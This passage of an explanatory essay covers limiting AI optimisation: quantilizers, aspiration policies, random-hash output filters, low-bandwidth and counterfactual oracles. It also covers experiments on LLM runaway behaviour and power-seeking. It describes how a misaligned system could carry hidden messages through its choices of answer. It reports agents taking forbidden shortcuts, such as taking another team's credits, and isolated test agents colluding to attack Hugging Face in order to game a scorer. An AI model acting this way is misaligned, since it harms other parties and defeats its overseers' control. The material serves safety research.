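Huang and colleagues instead use a pessimistic rule, which discourages the system from relying on high scores that the reward model can't support. Their algorithm samples answers and accepts or rejects each one so as to limit how far the result can stray from the model's usual behaviour. One setting fixes the level beyond which more samples no longer raise the score. They prove that performance then doesn't degrade however large N becomes, and their experiments on several tasks support this. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also uses pessimism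 to improve best-of-N. It leaves the existing reward model unchanged and avoids the extra computation of training several reward models and combining their scores.

Another method draws more directly on Simon's idea but applies it only to the secondary rewards. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents a system that maximises one main reward while keeping several secondary ones above set thresholds, for instance to make an answer as helpful as possible provided it is harmless enough. The thresholds protect the secondary goals, but if the error is in the main reward, maximising that reward still favours outputs that exploit the error.

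### Many choices in a row

A quantilizer's guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. If an agent takes ten steps with q = 0.1 at each, any action can become ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so any sequence of ten can become 10^10 times as likely. A sequence that people would produce once in ten billion attempts might then happen every time.

Quantilizing whole sequences keeps the risk from multiplying with each step. For example, an agent might choose two numbers between 0 and 1, aiming for a high total, with all numbers equally likely in its base distribution. If it picks each number from the top eighth, both are above 0.875. Only one in 64 pairs from the base distribution is like that, so a hidden harm could become 64 times more likely. If it instead picks from the top eighth of pairs, the total only has to be at least 1.5, and a hidden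 harm could become only 8 times more likely. But finding the best tenth of all ten-step plans takes much more computation than finding the best tenth of the options at each step.

If harms add up from one step to the next, separate choices are no worse than a single one and the factor stays at 1/q. But that assumption can fail badly. For example, a trading system might decide a million times whether to buy or sell one share, while a computer elsewhere records the decisions as ones and zeros and runs the result as a program. Each decision is ordinary, since people buy and sell about equally often, but the whole sequence could be the code for a dangerous AI.

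One compromise is to assume that each state of the world carries an unknown penalty and that these penalties add up over time. The guarantee then limits the share of time the agent spends in any state, relative to the share people spend there. Computing the best policy of this kind is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning, but the policy protects only against harms that the list of states can represent.

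### Aiming for a target at every step

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* handles sequences differently, by giving the agent a target region instead of a utility. The region, called an aspiration set, limits the expected totals of one or more quantities over the whole task. For example, a shopper's region might contain every way of buying ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each.

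With a single quantity and a single target number, the algorithm works roughly as follows. The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each state, and after each possible action. It then picks a candidate action by whatever criteria the designer likes. If the target lies within that action's range, the agent can take it. Otherwise it mixes the candidate with an action that errs in the other direction, choosing the probabilities so that the average is on target. Once it sees the next state, it moves the target to the same relative position in the new range:

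position = (target − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

new target = new lowest + position × (new highest − new lowest)

The first line uses the range for the action, and the second uses the range for the state that followed. Anything the agent has already gained counts towards the total.

Suppose the agent should buy an average of six batteries. A nearby shop has two boxes of four batteries each. A warehouse across town has four of these boxes, but it has only a 50% chance of being open. Either trip can produce an expected total anywhere from 0 to 8, and the target of 6 is three-quarters of the way up that range.

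If the agent finds the warehouse open, the range becomes 0 to 16 and the target moves to 12, so it buys three boxes. If the warehouse is closed, the range and the target are both 0. The average target is still 6. At the shop, the target stays at 6. No whole number of boxes gives exactly 6, so the agent tosses a coin to choose between one box and two. A maximiser would have bought every box it could.

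Both trips meet the target, so the agent can use other criteria to choose between them. The shop leads to 4 or 8 batteries and the warehouse to 0 or 12, so an agent that wants to avoid extreme results should go to the shop. A wider target gives the agent more freedom. If any average from 5 to 7 is acceptable, the chance of buying the second box at the shop can be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

The full algorithm handles several quantities at once. It provably meets any achievable target exactly in expectation, provided that the agent has a correct model of a finite environment in which no state recurs. The computation needed to plan each step grows manageably with the number of quantities. The paper doesn't prove a similar limit for the preparation beforehand, though its simulations were encouraging.

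They suggest several safety criteria for choosing among the remaining options. One measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, and steers the agent away from states where it would have that much influence. Another favours actions close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from people. They advise against minimising any of these measures outright, because a safety measure can be misspecified like any other score. Instead, the agent picks its actions at random, with better-rated actions more likely to be picked.

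Simple criteria can fail. Suppose an agent must end the week with 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. If it tries to keep its remaining target near the middle of what is still achievable, it picks six apples on each of the first two days. If it tries to keep each day's change small, it does nothing for four days, then has to pick two on the fifth and six on each of the last two. The two rules are meant to do much the same thing, but they produce opposite behaviour and neither avoids extreme actions.

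The guarantee also covers only the average of the quantities that someone chose to measure. An agent whose only target was the pre-industrial global temperature could meet it on average by choosing at random between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming. The designer could limit the chance of each, but would have to think of these outcomes first. A quantilizer's bound covers harms nobody has thought of, as long as people rarely cause them. Favouring actions close to a human default policy restores some of that protection, but it doesn't put a fixed limit on unknown harms, because the agent weighs this preference against other criteria.

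## Can a good-enough answer be taken from a system with aims of its own?

A quantilizer limits the damage from a wrong score only if the system carries out the random draw. We now assume that the score is right, so f covers everything the operator cares about in a battery, but that the system may prefer some passing designs for reasons of its own.

If the only requirement is a threshold, this system can return any member of S. D may be a tiny share of S, but in the running example it still has about a million members, and the system needs only one. Repeating the question doesn't help, since the system can choose the same way every time. Even if an operator asks for a thousand designs and picks one at random, all thousand might come from D.

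A lottery would work better if it came before the system's choice. The operator could rule out most of X at random and let the system choose from whatever remained of S. If the lottery removes enough of X, it will probably eliminate every dangerous output and still leave plenty of harmless outputs, because the harmless ones far outnumber the dangerous ones.

### Filtering the outputs with a random hash function

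Fischer (2024) works out a way to do this in *How to safely use an optimizer*, a post on LessWrong. Nobody can go through all of X and cross out members one by one, so the operator draws a random hash function h instead. This is a rule that gives every output a number from 0 to m − 1 in an arbitrary-looking way. An output is acceptable only if it scores below t and its number is 0:

R = {x in X : h(x) = 0}

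accepted outputs = S ∩ R

The sign ∩ means the outputs in both sets. The operator tells the system what f, t and h are, then checks both conditions on the output it returns. About one in m outputs has the number 0, and the system can't choose which ones. Fischer took the idea from proof-of-work, which blockchains use to make computers show that they have done a certain amount of calculation.

A simple way to build h is to use parity checks on outputs written as strings of ones and zeros. For each check, the operator tosses a coin for every position in the string to decide whether to include it. One more toss decides whether the included digits must contain an odd or an even number of ones. Any given string passes a check half the time, so it passes 40 checks with probability 2^−40, and the checks together form a hash function with m = 2^40 values. For strings of 100 digits, the operator needs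 40 × 101 = 4,040 coin tosses. Deciding separately whether each string passes would take at least 2^100 tosses.

The proofs below need only two facts about h. Each output gets the number 0 with probability 1/m, and any two different outputs x and y get their numbers independently of each other:

P(h(x) = 0 and h(y) = 0) = 1/m²

Parity checks satisfy this because two different strings differ in at least one position, and the coin for that position is equally likely to make their results differ or agree. Mathematicians call a family of functions with this property strongly universal.

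If the system can only minimise a single cost, the operator can combine the two conditions:

g(x) = max(f(x) − t, 0) + h(x)

Leaving aside an exact tie at t, g is 0 for accepted outputs and positive for all others.

### Proving the two bounds

The filter can fail by letting a dangerous output through or by leaving no acceptable output at all. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and each member of D survives with probability 1/m. Therefore:

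P(a dangerous output survives) ≤ |D| / m

This holds however capable the system is. If no dangerous output survives, the system can't return one that meets both conditions.

The other bound takes a few more steps. Let N be the number of members of S that survive. Its average, μ, is |S|/m. Each member contributes either 0 or 1 to N, with a variance of (1/m)(1 − 1/m), which is less than 1/m. The variances add up because any two members survive independently, so the variance of N is less than |S|/m, or μ. Chebyshev's inequality then limits how often N can stray far from its average. The chance that it lands at least a distance k away is at most its variance divided by k². If nothing survives, N is 0, which is a distance μ from the average, so:

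P(nothing survives) ≤ variance of N / μ² < μ / μ² = m / |S|

The operator therefore wants m to be much larger than D and much smaller than S. The table shows what this means when S has 2^60 members:

| Size of D | m | Chance that a dangerous output survives, at most | Chance that nothing survives, at most | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | 2^30 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in a billion | about a billion |
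| 2^20 | 2^40 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million | about a million |
| 2^20 | 2^50 | about 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2^50 | 2^55 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 32 | 32 |
| 2^59 | 2^59 | 1 (no protection) | 1 in 2 | 2 |

In the running example, D has 2^20 members. With m = 2^40, each bound is 2^−20, or about one in a million. The choice of m doesn't have to be exact, since any value from 2^30 to 2^50 keeps both bounds below one in a thousand.

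If D has 2^50 members, about one in a thousand good-enough outputs is dangerous. The best compromise is then m = 2^55, where each bound is 1/32. In general, the two bounds are equal when m = √(|D| × |S|), and each is then √(|D|/|S|). For both bounds to be one in a thousand or lower, D must be no larger than a millionth of S.

When half of S is dangerous, no m works. The product of the two bounds is |D|/|S| for any m, which is now 1/2, so they can't both be small. The method fails even if each output survives independently of the others, because the chance of keeping at least one safe output and no dangerous one is still at most 1/4. At the m that achieves this, a dangerous output survives half the time, and nothing survives in the remaining quarter of cases. If a misaligned system answers whenever it can, and picks a dangerous output whenever one survives, two-thirds of its answers would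 be dangerous, compared with half for a uniform random draw from S.

Fischer also describes a weighted version, which gives ordinary outputs a better chance of passing the filter. The proofs still work if total weight replaces the number of outputs. Suppose half of S is dangerous, but each dangerous output has only a millionth of the weight of a safe one. Then D has about a millionth of the total weight, and a suitable m brings both bounds down to about one in a thousand. Since the operator doesn't know which outputs are dangerous, the weights have to come from a base distribution in which such outputs are rare, as a quantilizer's do.

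### What the operator has to know

The operator can't calculate either bound without some idea of how large S and D are. Fischer thinks it should be feasible to choose m, because he expects D to be many orders of magnitude smaller than S (the claim his critics dispute). He suggests estimating S from similar problems, such as easier ones with known solutions, but admits it isn't entirely clear how to choose m in practice.

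In the running example, an operator could estimate the size of S by guessing outputs at random and counting how many pass. But a program that makes a billion guesses a second would find a passing output in about 18 minutes, and that output would already be a fair draw from S, so the operator wouldn't need an untrustworthy system. If X had 2^200 members, and S and D stayed the same size, guessing would take far longer than the age of the universe. The two bounds would stay the same because neither depends on the size of X. So the method is most useful where the operator can't estimate the size of S by sampling.

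Underestimating D is more dangerous than overestimating S. If S is much smaller than the operator believes, the filter will probably leave nothing, and the operator will notice that there is no answer. But if D has 2^45 members instead of 2^20, an m of 2^40 lets about 32 dangerous outputs through on average. If the system returns one of them, it passes both checks and the operator gets no warning.

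It is also easy to count designs when the bound applies to texts. Suppose each text has room for 60 bits of irrelevant detail, which is less than eight typed characters. One dangerous design can then be written as 2^60 different texts, and about a million of them pass a filter with m = 2^40. The bound is still correct, because D contains all 2^60 texts, but an operator who counted designs would have set m much too low. If every harmless design has equally many versions, multiplying m by 2^60 restores the original protection.

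The operator must draw h so that the system can neither predict nor influence it, and must ensure that the answer is the system's only route to the outside world. A system that answers selectively also weakens the guarantee. Fischer calls the method a last resort and would much prefer that nobody ever built a powerful system they couldn't trust.

### The extra work for the system

The filter makes the task harder. With m = 2^40, only about 2^20 of the 2^100 outputs in X are acceptable, so a successful answer represents 80 bits of optimisation instead of 40. A system that could easily meet the threshold might find no output that also has the right hash value.

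Fischer suggests that a milder filter might be enough for a system with limited abilities, if it makes dangerous outputs too hard to find, even if a few survive. Suppose a system can find outputs that take up to 85 bits of optimisation. Without a filter, it can reach both S, at 40 bits, and D, at 80. Setting m to 2^10 adds 10 bits to each, so the system can still reach S, at 50, but not D, at 90. This assumes that the effort of finding an output depends on how rare it is, which Fischer says he hasn't examined in detail. The assumption may well be false, since a system could know how to construct a rare output directly.

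A reader asked whether it would be better to train the weakest system that can meet the threshold. Fischer liked the suggestion but doubted that anyone could measure a system's strength and a task's difficulty well enough to match them. He had deliberately assumed the worst about the system, because its abilities might improve faster than people's understanding of how it works.

### Which questions have a checkable score?

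The method needs a score that the operator can compute, because a misaligned system could otherwise claim that a failing output passes. Fischer accepts that this limits the method to tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. He adds that the check can be any program, even a slow one such as a large language model, as long as the operator can explain to the system what counts as success.

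If a language model does the checking, it will wrongly give some texts a good score. These texts then belong to S, and also to D if they could cause serious harm. The filter treats those in D like any other dangerous output, so it will probably remove them all if they are rare enough. This is an advantage over searching for the highest-scoring answer, which tends to find such texts. Filtering is less suited to a ten-year plan, because the operator has only a forecast to check.

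Formal proofs in mathematics fit the method well, and Fischer believes the method could already extract them safely. Software may fit too. Another reader worried that an AI rewriting the world's software could insert a backdoor that works only when several obscure faults in code and hardware coincide. Testing would be unlikely to find it. Fischer thought this was the kind of problem the filter could solve, because such backdoors should be very rare among programs that meet a specification. That seems right for an elaborate backdoor, but the filter doesn't help with ordinary security holes, which are common enough to get through any filter that leaves a working program.

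### How much does one free bit matter?

If the filter leaves exactly two outputs, the system can still choose between them, which gives it one bit of influence. As with the cancer project's database, critics think even this is too much, while others reply that the bit will rarely control a detail that matters.

The arithmetic supports each side under different conditions. Let d be the share of S that is dangerous, and suppose the system returns a dangerous plan whenever at least one of the two is dangerous. Then:

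P(dangerous answer) = 1 − (1 − d)² = 2d − d²

| Share of S that is dangerous, d | Even draw | Choice between two survivors |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | One in a trillion | Two in a trillion |
| 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 92% | 92% | 99.4% |

One free bit at most doubles the chance of a dangerous plan, which hardly matters when such plans are rare. When they are common, one bit can add a lot, as the critics say, up to 25 percentage points. But in those cases a uniformly random draw from S would already be unacceptable, so the operator's main problem is the contents of S. If half of all plans used the leaky database, the system could raise the chance of a leak to 75%. That is bad, but well short of the near certainty it would have if it could choose the database directly.

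Another critic suggested that chaos could make one bit much more powerful. Small differences between two harmless plans might grow into large differences in the world, and a far-sighted system could choose the plan that happens to end in disaster. By the same formula, if each plan has an independent 10% chance of accidentally leading to disaster, a system that foresaw everything could raise the chance to 19%. To do this, it would need an extraordinary ability to predict chaotic events.

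The system has more influence when more outputs survive. With b free bits, it chooses among 2^b outputs, and the risk is at most 2^b times that of a uniform random draw. In the running example with m = 2^40, the system has about 20 free bits, so the risk can rise from one in a trillion to about one in a million.

The influence also adds up over many queries. After a thousand queries with those settings, the chance that a dangerous output has survived at least once is at most about one in a thousand. With bounds of 1/32, the guarantee is worthless after 32 queries. Even if no single answer is in D, the system's choices among the survivors could carry a message to a person or another system that knew how to read them. At 20 bits per query, a thousand answers could hold about 2,500 characters. An operator who expects to ask many questions therefore has a reason to choose a larger m and accept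 more failures. An answer's timing can also carry information, so the operator should release every answer after the same fixed delay.

### Asking for an answer that is unique

If only one answer is right, the system can't choose among right answers. For example, every whole number above 1 has only one list of prime factors in ascending order. Finding the factors of a very large number may be extremely hard, but checking them is easy. A misaligned system can fail to return the correct list, but it can't pass the check with a different one.

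In a comment on how a system might hide messages in its solutions, Dalrymple starts with the case where only one solution is correct. Ideally, he would like a proof that no other solution meets the specification, in addition to the proof his plan already requires. He then works towards the harder cases, where many solutions are correct.

Some solutions differ only in how they are written. Without the words "in ascending order", a system could factor 2,021 as 43 × 47 or as 47 × 43, and the order would convey one bit. It could list the 841 spheres of the twelve-dimensional arrangement in so many orders that its choice could carry nearly 7,000 bits, or about 870 characters of text. A computer can remove this freedom by sorting the spheres by their coordinates. Rotating the arrangement also changes the coordinates but not which spheres touch, so the operator would need to put it in a standard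 orientation too. Mathematicians call the result a normal form.

If a normal form is hard to compute, Dalrymple suggests keeping the solution inside the secure computer and only letting people ask questions about it. They must first prove that each question has the same answer for every equivalent version of the solution. For the spheres, they could ask how many pairs touch, but not for the coordinates of the first sphere on the list.

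Most practical problems have solutions that really differ. Two battery designs, for example, may use different materials. For such problems, Dalrymple would try to prove an upper limit on how many different behaviours the correct solutions allow. The most a system can convey by choosing among them, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so a choice among four conveys at most 2 bits. He thinks 2 bits a day might be acceptable. At that rate, a system would need four days to send one typed character and about 11 years to send a thousand.

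A battery specification would probably allow far more than four designs. When there are many correct designs, Dalrymple proposes controlling how the system samples from them. He would use GFlowNets, which are neural networks trained to produce a variety of good solutions instead of the single best one. The operator supplies certified random numbers, which determine what the network returns, and tries to prove that no correct solution is much more likely than it should be. Suppose 1,024 designs are correct and each should be equally likely. A network that always returns the same design can carry 10 bits through its bias, while one that draws evenly from a favoured half can carry only 1 bit.

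Dalrymple hadn't worked out the details. Someone who replied to his comment expected the method to need much more computation as the permitted leak approached zero, and guessed that about one bit per sentence might be feasible. At that rate a thousand sentences could carry a thousand bits, so the limit would stop a system from smuggling out a gigabyte of data but not a short message. Dalrymple also expects training to penalise needless complexity in designs, where a malicious system might hide something. He wanted to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025. Until someone shows that it works, the argument relies on training to fix a system whose training may already have failed.

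### Making an answer unique

An operator can turn almost any checkable question into one with a single answer. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* suggests asking for the shortest valid answer, with ties broken alphabetically. As with any best-output query, it is hard to check that no shorter or earlier answer exists.

The post proposes dealing with this through interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power questions a powerful system it doesn't trust. For example, someone who can't taste any difference between two wines can still test a person who claims they can. The tester secretly pours one of the two, asks which it is, and repeats this 20 times. A person who can't tell them apart has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting every answer right. Computer scientists have proved that similar exchanges can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable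 amount of memory, even if computing the answer directly would take impractically long. It is less clear how much extra work the powerful system would have to do to take part.

Choosing the shortest answer could also introduce a bias of its own. If the shortest plan for a difficult task is to build a powerful AI, the rule will select that plan even though the system had no influence over the result.

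In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a way to use random constraints to narrow the possible answers to one. He imagines a hostile genie in a bottle, and a filter that tells people only whether the genie has found a valid proof of some theorem. Each new question adds random constraints, and about half of all possible proofs satisfy each one. The operator varies the number of constraints to find the point where only one proof remains. The filter can then release that proof, because the genie has no alternative to choose. Christiano estimated that about 80 questions would be enough for a proof a trillion symbols long.

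Christiano's random constraints serve much the same purpose as Fischer's hash function, but they narrow the answers until only one is left, whereas Fischer needs only to eliminate D. Christiano's scheme also depends on rewarding or punishing a new genie after every question. After readers challenged his assumption about how the genies would respond to these incentives, he later added a note that the scheme doesn't work at all.

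Christiano acknowledges that even a perfect method for choosing one answer may not make that answer safe. If almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity, a cure that the genie had no part in choosing would probably do so too.

### Allowing only a short list of answers

An operator can write down a few acceptable answers in advance instead of filtering a huge set of outputs. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study this approach for oracles, which are systems that only answer questions. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can answer freely will give an answer that gets it released.

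A low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a fixed list. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no", and either word seems unlikely to persuade anyone to release a dangerous system. For more general questions, the operator could estimate the length of the shortest message that might be dangerous and allow only shorter ones. The oracle may still aim to escape, but none of the answers it can give would achieve this.

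The list could name every company on a stock exchange, with the question of which share will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke reward the oracle according to how its choice ranks at the end of the week:

reward = (number of companies − rank of the chosen company) / (number of companies − 1)

An oracle choosing among 100 companies earns 1 for the best, about 0.91 for the tenth best and 0 for the worst. The reward must depend only on the current question, so that the oracle has no incentive to plan across several answers. An oracle that cared about later rewards might give answers that were harmless separately but dangerous together.

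Using several oracles can bring the problem back. Suppose the operator trusts messages of up to 5 bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer. This is safe if the operator can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If the operator can only check the two halves together, the oracles have a reason to cooperate on a dangerous 10-bit message, and the operator's confidence in 5-bit messages doesn't extend to 10-bit ones.

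People read the oracle's answer before they know the outcome, so the answer may affect what happens. The share the oracle names may do best only because investors rush to buy it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. They also consider questions with no obvious measure of success, such as which research project to fund. The operator could fund the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out.

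A battery company could use such an oracle to choose among ten designs its engineers had already drawn up. It couldn't ask for a new design, because a useful design takes far more than a few bits to describe.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. Its reward gives it no reason to influence the reader. Each answer has a small chance of an erasure, meaning nobody will ever see it. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the actual outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down before people read the answer.

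The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when its answer has no readers to manipulate. To make it answer honestly in those cases, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average reward for reporting the true expected value. If F is the outcome and o is the oracle's forecast, one such rule is:

reward = −(F − o)² if there is an erasure, and 0 otherwise

For example, suppose a battery will cost either 80 or 120 euros in three months, with equal probability. A forecast of 100 is always wrong by 20, so its average reward when there is an erasure is −400. A forecast of 120 is right half the time and wrong by 40 the other half, so its average is −800.

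The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the difference by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see a forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for the forecasts that nobody saw, but not for the published ones. The experiment confirms what a simple learner learns from the reward, but it couldn't test resistance to manipulation because the network had no way to manipulate anyone.

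The design also restricts what an operator can ask. The question must be precise enough for a machine to judge the answer without anyone knowing what it was. To ask whether a medical treatment works, the operator must arrange for a real trial to go ahead after an erasure. The operator also can't put the same question to another oracle after an erasure, because the first might then predict that people will read an answer after all. Learning is slow too, since the oracle gets feedback only from erasures. If these happen 1% of the time, 500 training examples take about 50,000 questions.

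This protection works only on a system that aims for the reward. If training has produced a system with a different aim, such as influencing what its readers do next, a reward of 0 won't stop it from trying. A fixed list or a random filter still limits such a system, because the operator can reject any answer that fails the check without knowing the system's aims.

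## Do current AI systems stop when they have done enough?

Most people who use AI describe a task to a language model in ordinary words and rely on it to stop when it has finished, with no random filter or fixed list of answers to protect them. Nobody programs a threshold into these models, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether they treat "enough" as a reason to stop.

### Holding a quantity at its target

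A simple test is to give a model a quantity to keep steady, so that too much is as bad as too little. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in this way. The quantity drifts up or down at random, and at each step the model replies with an amount to add. It then sees the new level and a reward, which falls as the level moves away from the target. Each model played each of four such games ten times, for 100 steps each time.

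Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, A and B, they often started well and then let one of them run away. These steps come from one of GPT-4o mini's games:

| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A's distance from target afterwards | B's distance from target afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 287 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 309 |
| 33 | 0 | 25 | 7 | 354 |
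| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | 10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 10,978 |

Before the last step, A was 6 below its target, and the model added exactly 6. It was still managing A correctly while B was almost 11,000 too high.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may begin to copy their own recent actions instead of following the original instructions. This fits the pattern better than their comparison to a runaway optimiser, because a system maximising its reward would have stopped adding to B, since the reward fell as B rose, and would have had no reason to raise the amount by five at a time. They also suggest that the models may assume by default that more is better, or have trouble keeping track of two goals. In a game about harvesting food that grows back, one of the models took too little, which a general habit of maximising wouldn't explain.

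A later account, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that the models usually didn't recover once they had switched, though some games went well to the end. The paper prints selected failures and no overall scores, so it doesn't establish how common the failures were. Much more capable models have appeared since. The experiment shows that a model can understand a limit, respect it for dozens of steps and then stop respecting it, but it is weak evidence that the model wanted more of B.

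### A capped reward that the agent can collect directly

Pihlakas argues that goals with an upper limit should make AI safer, because they lower the stakes and reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether agents can still game a reward that has a cap. The agents were small programs that learned by trial and error in a grid world, not language models.

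Each agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for a reward of up to 1. It also had three needs, which grew over time: to see new things, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5. The agent's total discomfort, D, was the sum of their squares, so it started at 0.75, and the agent earned an extra reward whenever D fell:

extra reward at step t = D(t) − D(t+1)

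These rewards sum to D(0) − D(T) over T steps because the terms in the middle cancel. D is never negative, so the total can't exceed 0.75 however the agent behaves.

In some runs, Metoyer gave the agent a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start earns the full 0.75, and the agent can still finish the task afterward. Finishing by the shortest route, which typically took 17 of the 640 steps allowed, earns about 0.98. The best plan is therefore to press the button once or twice and still reach the goal. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found that finishing could beat the 0.75 cap on all of them.

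The agents didn't learn this plan. Without the button, 71 of 80 agents learned the task, but only 2 of 80 did with it. In another grid world, all 20 agents learned the task without the button and none did with it. Agents with the button ended up acting almost at random. In one comparison, 11 of 20 agents learned the task from the task's reward alone, but only 1 of 20 did when they also had needs they could reset. With a penalty of 0.1 for each button press, agents learned the task in every run.

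As the mathematics implied, the cap meant that no agent could gain by pressing the button forever, but the learning process failed. A designer can therefore prove that the best behaviour under a capped reward is sensible and still get a system that behaves differently. However, these agents were useless rather than dangerous, and they started by acting at random, whereas a language model starts with what it has learned from human text.

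### Does reinforcement learning make models seek power?

Language models usually learn first to imitate text and later, through reinforcement learning, to produce answers that earn a reward. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether this later stage makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks covering six behaviours, including evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour.

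*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The researchers tested 16 saved versions of the model, and GPT-4o judged the answers. After the model had learned from example answers, 19 of its 76 responses showed instrumental reasoning. The count rose to 29 after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The model then went through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, mostly in subjects such as maths and coding. The count reached 35 early in this stage and fell to 9 in the finished model. In a larger model from the same family, the count fell from 27 after training on example answers to 17 in the final version.

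A reward for a correct answer resembles a threshold, because a correct answer can't become more correct. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a maths or coding task also gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or protect itself, much as gaining influence wouldn't improve an arrangement of spheres. This might explain the eventual fall, but not the early rise. The rise is also less certain, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% for the final model.

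The benchmark measures what a model writes about a scenario, not what it does after finishing a job. The wording of some scenarios is also close to a request for the behaviour. In one, the model has to describe how it would handle sceptics at a climate conference, including any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes a related objection from Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who argue that conflicting instructions may explain such results without any genuine instrumental goal.

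### Tasks with an honest route and a shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tried to avoid these problems by giving agents ordinary office work. Each of its seven tasks has a clear goal, such as preventing a slowdown in a cloud service whose budget has run short. The agent can reach the goal in an official way or by a shortcut that the rules normally forbid, such as taking credits from another team. The prompt never mentions the shortcut. Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

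The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%, including some in which the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. With only 168 runs per model, a model that takes the shortcut almost 2% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of never taking it in the test.

The conditions show what made the shortcut more or less likely:

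| Change | Compared with | Effect on the rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The official route is blocked | Normal task | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | Normal task | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | Normal task | +4.8 |
| The task is critical | Normal task | 0.0 |
| The permitted shortcut no longer helps | Permitted and useful shortcut | −7.6 |

When the official route was open, agents completed 98.9% of the tasks, nearly always by that route. A satisficer would behave this way, but so would a maximiser that gains nothing from exceeding the requirements. The scoring doesn't measure whether an agent keeps working after it has finished.

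Blocking the ordinary route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. This fits the earlier argument that an AI again has a reason to seek extra power when ordinary means can't reach the threshold. In one of these runs, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took them from another team's account. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

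Confusion about the rules probably doesn't explain most of the cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear evidence in 83 of the 86 runs that the agent took the shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of these the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that stated the limits. A follow-up with the two Gemini models suggests a simple remedy. They took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of the policy worked equally well.

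### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A much larger case occurred outside any planned study of power-seeking. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can break into software. Each agent had to use a specified weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by accident.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test's automatic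 scorer worked.

Capturing a flag is about as limited as a goal can be, since a second flag adds nothing. But a limited goal doesn't restrict how an agent reaches it, just as the 0.95 rule for the pink car allowed the agent to take over the paint factories. Any course of action that would make the scorer report success counted as a passing output.

The agents had found a way to get correct flags within hours, long before the attack. They kept going because they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. METR's understanding is that OpenAI hadn't implemented this check, so the agents could already have passed. They partly resemble Bostrom's AI, which keeps recounting its paperclips even though it is almost certain it has succeeded. But these agents believed they were failing, so their situation is closer to the case in *Instrumental Choices* where the official route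 is blocked.

METR reports that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. At least one refused because it considered the plan malicious, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, so the situation didn't force every agent to take part. The 1,200 agents are a small share of those launched, but the others didn't necessarily choose to behave well, since many may never have found the message board. METR's team had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, which it says were often unreliable.

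### Persistence and permission

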